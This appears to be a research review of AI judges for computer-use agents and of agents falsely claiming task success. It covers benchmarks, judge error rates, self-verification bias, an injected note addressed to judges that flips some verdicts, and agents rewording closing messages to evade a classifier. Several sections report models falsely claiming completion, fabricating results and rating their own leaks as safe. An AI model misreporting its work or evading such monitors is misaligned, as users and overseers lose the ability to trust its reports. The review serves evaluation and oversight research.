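| Change to the judge's input or settings | Verdicts that flipped | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the text of the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% | down 7.2 points |
| Remove only the reasoning | 11.6% | down 1.8 points |
| Use different screenshots, or remove the marker that shows each click | 5–7% | less than half a point |
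| Change nothing but add randomness to the judge's output | 6–9% | almost none |

Changing the screenshots had no more effect than running the same judge again with some randomness. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed judges' accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so an agent that confidently claims success can fool them.

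The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Removing the text made judges less accurate, especially on the web, where the text shows what the agent typed and the last few screenshots may not. Showing that the text causes leniency would require evidence that judges catch more failures without it, which the overall accuracy figures don't provide. Removing only the agent's reasoning, where it is most likely to claim success, had a much smaller effect than removing both its reasoning and its actions. Every version of the test included at least one screenshot, so the test shows that the number of screenshots matters little but doesn't show that judges could do without them.

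A judge may also accept a run simply because nothing in it looks wrong. AgentHorizon is the benchmark of desktop recordings in which some are paired with the instruction for a similar task. Lù and colleagues showed Qwen 3.6 27B the benchmark's recordings without any instruction, and the model called 98.9% of them successful. No one can judge a run's success without knowing its goal, but the model treated orderly work as success by default. A judge that reads the instruction carelessly could make the same mistake with a failed run that looks tidy.

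### More reasoning, more attempts and more judges

Letting a model reason for longer before its verdict helped a little. Sun and colleagues found a gain of 2.8 points for a small Qwen model, 0.9 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 went from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest. They conclude that extra reasoning helps weak judges most, but the models didn't all start from the same level of reasoning. The small Qwen model went from no extended reasoning to some, while Claude went from a very high setting to a higher one. The results don't show how well Claude or GPT-5.5 would do without extended reasoning.

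Reasoning can help a lot when the judge has all the information it needs. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested models on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two written answers. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. A judge can check a written answer by working through the problem itself, but it can't work out what was in a dialog box missing from its screenshots.

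Running a judge several times doesn't add evidence. With some randomness in its output, 6 to 9% of verdicts changed from one attempt to the next, but accuracy stayed about the same because about as many verdicts went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. These changes hardly matter for someone measuring an agent's average success rate over a thousand runs, but they matter more for someone relying on a single verdict.

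A majority vote would help a lot if the judges made different mistakes. For three judges that are each right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent:

P(majority is right) = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point. The judges tend to fail on the same runs, so the second and third votes often repeat the first judge's error. Choosing judges from different companies makes little difference. The average kappa between two judges' verdicts was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

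Even so, on 99% of runs at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. Much of that 99% comes from combining strict judges with lenient ones, so it doesn't show that better use of their verdicts would solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes, and GPT-5.2 caught 92.2% of the failures. At least one of them was therefore right on at least 95% of all runs, although their own accuracies were 69.4% and 83.9%. A judge that accepted every run and one that rejected every run would together reach 100%, but their verdicts would be useless. How to tell which judge is right on a given run remains an open problem.

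Another option is to give the judge better evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that searches the run's record for evidence, reached 70.4% accuracy on OSReward's hard set. Rosset and colleagues report false acceptance rates of 1 to 8% for a verifier that selects screenshots for each requirement.

### Longer runs

Judges have more trouble with long runs. Sun and colleagues also compared eight judges with the checking programs of OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. Accuracy was 76% on runs of up to 16 steps and 57% on longer ones, and the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37%. In 88% of all disagreements, the judge accepted a run that the program rejected. Sun and colleagues note that five screenshots from the end of a long run often can't confirm what happened earlier.

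Errors in the checking programs probably explain some of these disagreements. Dong and colleagues audited recorded failures and found that in about one in ten, a checker had rejected valid work. But these errors don't easily explain why the judges did so much worse on longer runs, unless the checkers are also worse on longer tasks.

AgentHorizon avoids the problem of missing screenshots by giving judges access to the whole recording, up to 300 screenshots. The median recording has 121 steps. Lù and colleagues classed 528 of the recordings as harder because three open-weight models gave the right verdict on them in at most 18 of 24 attempts. The best judge on this group was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording. It accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 80.9%.

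When GPT-5.5 received the whole recording at once instead, it accepted only 56.4% of the successes and caught 80.7% of the failures. On OSReward it had been about equally good at both, so the same model can be balanced on one test and strict on another. Qwen 3.6 27B was more lenient, accepting 93.8% of the successes and catching 61.5% of the failures. Anyone planning to use a judge therefore needs to measure both kinds of error on tasks like their own.

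The judges had particular trouble recognizing harmful side effects. In one recording, a message went to an all-staff channel instead of the one the instruction called for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Claude also made the opposite error, rejecting a good run because it judged that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder.

AgentHorizon's failures are all near misses. Real agents also crash, get stuck in loops or drift from the goal, and those failures may be easier for judges to catch. On the 683 easier recordings, Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 96.0%.

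### The cost of a verdict and OS-Shepherd

Judging all of OSReward once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost between $86 and $100, or 8 to 10 cents per run. GPT-5.5 cost about $45 and Gemini 3 Flash about $2. Even the most expensive judge is cheap for a person who wants a second opinion on one task, but training an agent may require a judge to score every practice run. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest round of reinforcement learning needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

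They trained two cheaper judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, starting from open-weight Qwen models. First they collected runs on several platforms and had strong judges give over 320,000 verdicts on them. They kept a run only if its verdicts were nearly unanimous. This avoided the cost of human labels but couldn't remove mistakes that all the judges shared.

The models then learned from about 97,000 written judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs. Most of these were false successes that the model misjudged by default but judged correctly in some repeated attempts. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong one in the proper format earned 0.1, and anything in the wrong format earned 0. The figures below are percentages.

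| Judge | Test set | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | full | 76.7 | 98.9 | 59.9 | 79.4 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | full | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | hard | 39.4 | 97.7 | 14.1 | 55.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | hard | 60.2 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | hard | 51.1 | 83.7 | 36.9 | 60.3 |
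| OS-Shepherd-35B | hard | 62.7 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 64.3 |

OS-Shepherd-9B caught four times as many hard failures as the model it started from, but it also wrongly rejected many more successes. Its accuracy on the hard set rose by 21 points and its balanced accuracy by 6. So the training improved its judgment somewhat and made it much stricter. Sun and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning stage changed which errors the model made but hardly changed how many.

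Judging the full set with OS-Shepherd-9B costs about $1.36, and the same round of reinforcement learning would cost about $68. Sun and colleagues report that it leads every similarly priced judge on the hard set, and it does in accuracy, with 60.2% to Gemini 3 Flash's 57.0%. But Gemini has higher balanced accuracy, 65.2% to 61.9%, and costs about 70 cents more. OS-Shepherd may still be the better choice for training, where accepting a failed run rewards the agent for bad work.

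The improvement also carried over to other benchmarks. The two OS-Shepherd models agreed with the checkers of OSWorld and AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, more often than any other open-weight judge, although they weren't trained on any of those tasks. The larger model did about as well as the smaller one on these benchmarks. This is a better result than the trained judge in *CUARewardBench* achieved on single steps, possibly because OS-Shepherd learned from far more runs across several platforms.

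### Judges in use

A judge's precision can fall sharply when it moves from a balanced test to an agent that usually fails. *OSReward* has GPT-5-mini accepting 93.8% of successes and 19.8% of failures, which gives a precision of 0.78 on that test's mix of runs. Suppose instead that an agent succeeds on only 20% of its tasks:

Precision = (0.2 × 0.938) / (0.2 × 0.938 + 0.8 × 0.198) ≈ 0.54

*One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) tests a method that lets an agent adapt while it works, using runs that a GPT-5-mini judge has accepted. On VisualWebArena, where the agent succeeded on about 21% of tasks, 51% of the runs the judge accepted had actually succeeded. The judge also missed between two and four of every ten real successes on the paper's web tasks.

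Replacing GPT-5-mini with the benchmark's own checker, a perfect judge, changed the agent's success rate by no more than it normally varied between runs. So this method could tolerate a judge that was wrong about half the runs it accepted, though that error rate would be too high for a person relying on the judge to confirm that a payment had gone through.

In *CUA-Universe*, the environment covering 16 applications, the judge did far better. When people re-scored 480 runs that the judge had accepted, they found 475 complete successes and five partial ones. Of 480 runs that the judge had rejected, 25 were complete successes. This shows that a judge can be very reliable in a particular environment. However, the tasks were the environment's own, and the judge accepted only runs it scored at 0.75 or higher, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar software or on near misses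 like those in AgentHorizon.

### Newer models

The newest Claude model in OSReward is Opus 4.8, from May 2026. Subramanian tested later models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly as judges of written answers. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1%. Those scores don't show how well either model would judge a long run from screenshots.

Subramanian also tested whether a note addressed to the judge could change its verdict, by adding one to the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning, 1.1% with reasoning, and 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. It reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts by Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model. The newest large models are good at ignoring open attempts to influence them. An agent's honest but mistaken report of success is harder to guard against because it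 looks like ordinary evidence.

Most of Subramanian's study is about a cheaper kind of judge called a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The best decision models matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning at comparing written answers, but trailed it by 10 to 12 points on long inputs. That is a serious drawback for judging agents, because their records can run to hundreds of steps.

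## How often do agents report success when they have failed?

An agent that fails a task may admit it, stop without saying whether it succeeded, or report success. A false report of success is especially harmful because it gives the user no reason to check the work. For example, an airline's agent might say that it has paid a $686 refund when the database shows no payment.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted cases where agents reported success after failing, using two collections of published runs. The study is a single-author workshop paper and several of its comparisons are misleading, but the raw counts are still useful.

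### Customer-service agents

The larger collection has 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests to an airline, a shop or a telecom company while another model plays the customer. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each run, a program compared the system's final state with the correct one. By that test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

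Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set signals completion, with phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The second signals an admission or a handover, with phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani classified a message that matched only the first set as a false success, and one that matched only the second as an honest failure. The remaining 361 matched both sets or neither, and Advani classified them as ambiguous.

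| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, % of failures | False successes, % of all runs | Honest failures, % of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 10 | 38 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 10 | 28 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 0.4 | 79 |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36 | 6 | 44 |

The 616 false successes make up 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. A user who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs to know how often success claims are false. If every successful run ended with such a claim, the share of false claims would be 616 / (8,146 + 616), or 7%. It would be higher if some successful runs ended without one.

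Human labels for 200 of the failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures, agreed with the phrase search on 91.5%. Advani reports a kappa of 0.86, though the published counts imply about 0.84. So the search is good at recognizing messages that claim success, but those claims may be true. An agent can correctly say that it has cancelled an order and still fail the task because it refunded the wrong card. The checking program can also wrongly fail an agent, like the one that correctly reported a total of $708, and that agent could then count as a false success.

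False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30 to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These are shares of each model's own failures, so a model that rarely fails could have a high share and still produce few false successes. The share also depends on the domain, so a model that failed mostly on telecom tasks would have a lower share than one that failed mostly on retail tasks.

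Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that it tended to give reasons why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. More reasoning may therefore not prevent false reports, but evidence from one model isn't enough to conclude that it causes them.

### The low rate in telecom

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state. If an agent wrongly claims to have restored mobile data, the customer may therefore tell it straight away that the phone still doesn't work.

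This could explain why the rate was only 3%, but Advani rightly treats it as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the study, and it had only 15 false successes. It also differs from the other two domains in ways unrelated to who can observe the system. Its tasks involve troubleshooting, and agents succeeded on 89% of them, compared with 78% in the other domains.

The phrase search may also work less well in telecom. Many of its phrases concern bookings, orders and refunds, so it could miss "your data is working again". But a message like that would usually match neither set of phrases and count as ambiguous. Only 18% of telecom failures were ambiguous, so even if all of them were missed false successes, the false success rate would be 21%, less than half the rate in the other domains. A better test would use the same airline tasks throughout and let the customer see the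 booking in only some runs.

### Coding agents

The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to do errands in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. At the end, the agent can write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani didn't have to interpret the agent's wording. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than those in the tau2-bench runs.

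Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them. The other two reported a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) the status was "success".

| Group of runs, for the two designs kept | Runs | False successes, % |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a status | 1,879 | 76 |
| All runs with the status "success" | 2,014 | 71 |
| All failed runs, if every run without a status failed | 2,921 | 49 |
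| All runs | 3,510 | 41 |

About seven in ten of these agents' claims of success were false. But the agents used old models and usually failed the tasks they were given, so this rate is weak evidence about current agents.

Agents that failed were more likely to report success on the easiest tasks (88% of failures) than on the hardest (70%), perhaps because agents can usually fix the errors they notice in easy tasks. The rate also varied by app, from 65% for Amazon tasks to over 94% for Spotify. Advani suggests that a failed purchase is more obvious than a failure in a task that mostly involves reading.

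### Why the judges missed them

Advani gave five judge models about 95 false successes and 105 true successes from tau2-bench and asked them whether the agent had completed each task. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The best AUROC under any prompt was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.49 when it read the whole run.

Confident wording seems to be part of the cause. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with an admission of failure. OSReward's judges also tended to accept failed work.

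But the judges did little better when Advani removed the closing message. Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.640 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.521, while DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. With only about 100 runs of each kind, changes this small could be due to chance. The judges may also have done poorly because these tasks depend on detailed company rules, so a run can look orderly at every step and still end with the wrong refund.

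To test whether the judges lacked information, Advani gave three of them the full task specification, including the list of expected actions. Sonnet scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.576 on the same prompt without it, so the extra information may have helped a little, although 0.632 is still a poor score for a judge that knew the expected actions. Advani concludes that the judges had enough information but didn't use it, based on a less fair comparison with the 0.640 Sonnet scored without the closing message.

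The AppWorld test of judges is much less informative because every run in it had failed. Its score measured whether judges rated false successes as more likely to have failed than honest failures. A perfect judge would call every run a failure with full confidence and get an AUROC of 0.5, so the best judge's 0.54 doesn't measure how well judges detect failure.

### Counting words instead

Advani also trained simple classifiers to tell false successes from true ones by the words in a run. The method, called TF-IDF, gives each word or pair of words a weight that is higher if it is frequent in this run and rare in others. In its usual form:

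weight = (1 + ln n) × ln(N / N_w)

Here n is the number of times the word appears in the run, N is the number of runs, and N_w is the number of runs that contain the word. The logistic regression classifier multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability. The XGBoost classifier combines 300 small decision trees.

| What was new in the test runs | Logistic regression, AUROC | XGBoost, AUROC |
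|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| The model behind the agent | 0.904 | 0.913 |
| The tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 |
| The domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 |

On new tasks, both classifiers did far better than any of the judges. A neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.827, so its extra complexity did not help.

A classifier that uses word counts may be separating messages that claim completion from messages that don't, which is easier than telling true claims from false ones. Every false success contains a claim of completion because Advani selected them that way. Some true successes probably don't, since the right outcome in customer service is sometimes to refuse a request, so this difference alone could improve a classifier's score. The 30 most useful features for XGBoost included "has been" and "successfully", but also "i cannot" and "to a human".

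Advani tested for this problem. Removing those 30 features lowered XGBoost's AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier that never saw the closing message still scored 0.924, so the useful information isn't confined to that message. But both checks appear to use random splits, with the same tasks in training and testing, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. A more convincing test would use new tasks and compare false claims only with true claims.

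The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95, but its test groups add up to the 1,879 failed runs, so it was tested only on failures. It predicted which failing agents had written "success", which anyone monitoring the agent could read in the status field. The score therefore doesn't show whether the classifier can tell a false report of success from a true one.

Advani proposes using the tau2-bench classifier to pick runs for a person to review. When it flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false successes, and half its flags are correct. The paper compares this with 13% for the best judge, but the two figures come from different mixes of runs:

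Share of false successes in the sample = flagged share × precision / recall

Classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 0.07

Judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 0.45

If 45% of the runs are false successes, a judge that flags a tenth of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The comparison therefore exaggerates the classifier's lead, but the lead is real, because only about 11% of the judge's flags would be correct on the classifier's mix of runs.

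The 72% is probably too optimistic for new tasks as well. The published recall and precision figures imply an AUROC of at least about 0.91, which matches the test results on familiar tasks, but the AUROC on new tasks was 0.83.

### Would the classifier survive a new domain or a trained opponent?

A classifier trained on airline runs loses most of its advantage on retail runs, and vice versa. Logistic regression drops to about 0.69, only slightly above the best judge. Adding 100 labeled false successes and 100 failures that the agent didn't report as successes from the new domain brings it back to 0.83, but the same examples make XGBoost worse. Only about one run in ten is a false success in these domains, so a company would need to check roughly 1,000 runs to find 100.

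Age is a problem too. A classifier trained on 2024 runs from the benchmark's previous version scored at most 0.73 on the newer runs.

An agent that lost reward whenever the classifier flagged it would probably learn to evade it. The classifier never checks the database, so the agent could change its wording instead of doing the task properly. Advani didn't train such an agent, but did ask GPT-4o to rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. The classifier put the probability of false success above 0.5 for only 10 of them.

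Rewriting only the last message turned all 50 runs into false successes, so the classifier was right about those 10 and missed the other 40. Advani instead counts the 10 as the cases where the rewriting fooled the classifier. The classifier had never seen honest failures in training, which may explain some of the misses.

### Failures the agent could see

Some agents report success because they haven't noticed a failure, but agents also do so when the failure is visible. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with a visible tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed program. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely reported success in 22.8% of their responses.

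Pressure from the user seems to raise the rate a great deal. In the first three models tested, it was 85% when the prompt forced a choice between answers, but close to zero when the request was neutral. Each kind of prompt was used with different tasks, so the tasks could account for some of the gap.

Telling the models not to make unsupported claims reduced the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring them to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34% to 3% with the instruction alone and to zero with the four fields. The rate for Nemotron Super 3, an open-weight model, fell only from 26.5% to 20.5% with the instruction, but to 2% with the fields. Since a tool failed in every task, the experiment can't show whether the fields would also make agents deny real successes.

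Sometimes an agent reports completing an action it never tried. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested models that had a tool for saving information to memory. In 10.4% of responses, the model said it had saved a preference but had not called the tool. A program could catch these false reports by comparing them with the log of tool calls.

The rate is much higher on hard programming tasks. Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, analysed 2,980 failed runs on 45 difficult command-line tasks. Agents claimed success in 84.3% of the failed runs and 80.6% of the successful ones, so a claim of success was almost no help in telling whether a run had succeeded. In 65.4% of the failures, the agent had also run its own checks and read them as passing. Park works for Turing, which sells training and evaluation data. The tasks are among the hardest in its set, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday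 coding.

Agents sometimes falsely report success when much of the task is still undone. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. Few or none of their false reports came after they had made more than three quarters of the required progress. Some came when the agent had made no progress, perhaps because it used the report to end the run, and most of the others came partway through the task. Some models also often made the opposite error of reaching the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them.

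### What developers report

Developers publish some figures of their own in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table uses figures from OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A programming task that is impossible to complete | Falsely claimed completion in 29% of samples (GPT-5.4: 7%; GPT-5.3 Codex: 10%) |
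| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summarize a prepared coding record that contains failures | Failed to disclose them 3.7% of the time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated ChatGPT conversations | Misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports | About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
| GPT-6 Astra | A task that needs web search, with the search tool unavailable | Failed to mention the problem 1.6% of the time (GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8%) |

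These results can't be compared directly. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, ran the impossible programming task. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the deception rate on that task for GPT-5, an earlier model, fell from 57% to 2.1% when Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception. GPT-5.5's 29% may depend just as heavily on the definition.

The search result also changed when OpenAI updated the test later in September. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool 10 times as often as Astra. After the update, the ratio was almost 50. Astra did much better in both versions, but the task was very simple and the failure was easy to see.

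OpenAI warns that its coding test is designed to provoke dishonest reports, so the rates shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary use. It ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such reports.

The simulated conversations are closer to ordinary use, but OpenAI gives the 30% drop as a relative change and didn't correct its statistical test for the number of behaviours it compared. OpenAI also saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results in its internal coding work. In one research draft, the model wrote that it had computed and verified an equation when it had done neither. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks.

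## Is a model worse at checking its own work than someone else's?

Agents often test their work before reporting it finished. On the difficult command-line tasks that Park analysed, agents ran a check in 76.4% of the successful runs and 76.8% of the failed ones, so the fact that an agent had run a check was no reason to trust its result. Another model might have checked the work better, for any of three reasons.

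A model checking its own work may repeat the misreading that caused the error. One of Park's tasks involved a database that keeps several copies of its data, and a deleted entry had to stay deleted even if one copy missed the deletion. The agent never looked at the records of past deletions. All 14 of its tests passed, but none included a copy that had missed a deletion, and a deleted entry came back. To isolate this cause, an experimenter could show the same wrong work to the model that produced it and to other models, each in a new conversation and with the author hidden. The experimenter could also have the original model redo the task from scratch to see whether it makes the same mistake.

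The agent's earlier reasoning may also bias the check. By the end of a run, the conversation contains a long argument for the chosen solution, and the model reads all of it before giving a verdict. The right way to test for this bias is to have one model judge the same work twice, once at the end of the original conversation and once in a new one.

A model may rate its own output more favorably than other models' output, a tendency known as self-preference. An experimenter can test for this by changing only the stated author of a piece of work. But the model might recognize its own style without being told, so the experimenter should also compare its ratings of its own work with its ratings of equally good work by other models.

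### The early debate

Researchers first asked the simpler question of whether a model could improve its answers without outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

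| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, the researchers used the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction using this method. It keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and it gives the model extra guesses on multiple-choice questions. Without it, every model did worse after reviewing its work.

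The size of the drop depended on the model and the wording of the request. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell by 13 questions in its sample of 200. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by only one question in 200 when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain, a difference that could easily be chance. With the same prompt, Llama 2's score fell from 62.0% to 41.5%.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined the question using puzzles and planning problems, where a program can check every answer. In Game of 24, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to stack blocks, and a "mystery" version disguised the same problems with unrelated words. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to propose an answer,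 get a verdict and try again. The table gives percentages, and the success rates are based on 100 problems of each kind.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as checker | Solved with a program as checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
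| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

GPT-4 was far too strict on two of these tasks, unlike most of the judges of computer-use runs. It rejected nearly every correct answer in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, so its balanced accuracy was about 49% and 51%, no better than always giving the same verdict. On Game of 24 its balanced accuracy was about 84%, but self-checking still didn't help. Only 5 in 100 first attempts were right, and at the published error rates GPT-4 would accept about 4 of those and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones. In Blocksworld, where more of its first attempts were right, self-checking raised its success rate.

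The program told GPT-4 only whether each answer was right. More detailed feedback helped a lot in Blocksworld but not in the other tasks. The basic feedback worked about as well as asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times with no feedback and letting the program pick out a correct answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from the program's reliable checking, which helped even without a critique.

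This also supports the more hopeful view that self-checking can work if the check brings in new information, such as a test result. But a test the agent designs itself may add little. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions of engineering code. In 55% of them, the agent had both tested too few cases and used checks too general to verify the numbers. In a simulation of a moving elastic object, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to calculate, so code that predicted no movement would have passed.

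Neither Huang nor Stechly compared a model's verdicts on its own work with its verdicts on someone else's. Their results show that self-checking often failed, but not that it failed because the work was the model's own.

### The same work, attributed to someone else

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made that comparison by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The measure is the share of the model's ability to recover from an error that disappears when the error seems to be its own:

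Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its success rate is 65% lower on its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the models could correct the same errors when they came from the user.

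The two conditions differed in more than the apparent author. A user's message calls for a response, but a model has to interrupt itself to correct an error it has just written. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often failed to start a check they were capable of making.

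Training seems to be part of the cause. Tsui found that typical examples in several common training sets contain no self-correcting words such as "wait" or "however". Further training on 5,306 examples, most of which probably contained such corrections, reduced one small model's blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that a range of open-weight models, including some without such reasoning training, could correct errors planted in their own reasoning.

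The blind spot looks much less important for errors that models make naturally. Tsui collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The errors they caught are ones they could recognize but had missed in their own work. Most of the others may have been too hard for the models to detect in anyone's work.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a setting closer to the way coding agents work. Models wrote a patch (a change to existing code) to fix a software problem, then rated how likely it was to be correct. The study checked these ratings against the project's own tests. Models could see the same patch either in the conversation where they had written it or in a new one, where it was presented as supplied by the user.

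| Where the model rated the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In answer to a follow-up question | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the patch | 0.89 |

Scores rose more for bad patches than for good ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. A shared misreading can't explain this, because the ratings in a new conversation were almost perfect. The author's name can't explain it either. When the researchers kept the patch in the user's message and changed only its supposed author, average ratings of insecure code typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale.

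When a model rated another model's patch that was presented as its own previous turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias therefore seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognize their own answers. But their paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ratings in this comparison, so some of the difference may come from using different raters. In their wider tests, where models rated their own and each other's patches, the bias was also strongest when a model rated its own.

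In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving one model more room to reason had no consistent effect on the bias. The tasks were short and simple, so the experiments don't show how large the bias would be after a hundred steps of real work.

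A developer who tests a model on other agents' work and then asks it to review its own work in the same conversation could therefore overestimate how many errors it will catch.

### Errors that a model would make again

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier reasoning, but the same model still does the checking. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using the same model matters, with six small open-weight models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them.

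All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, the researchers found odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

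Much of this is probably because a model repeats its original misreading when it checks its answer, and so agrees with itself. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. The models were small and the images required expert knowledge, so the effect could be weaker for a large model checking whether a form has been saved.

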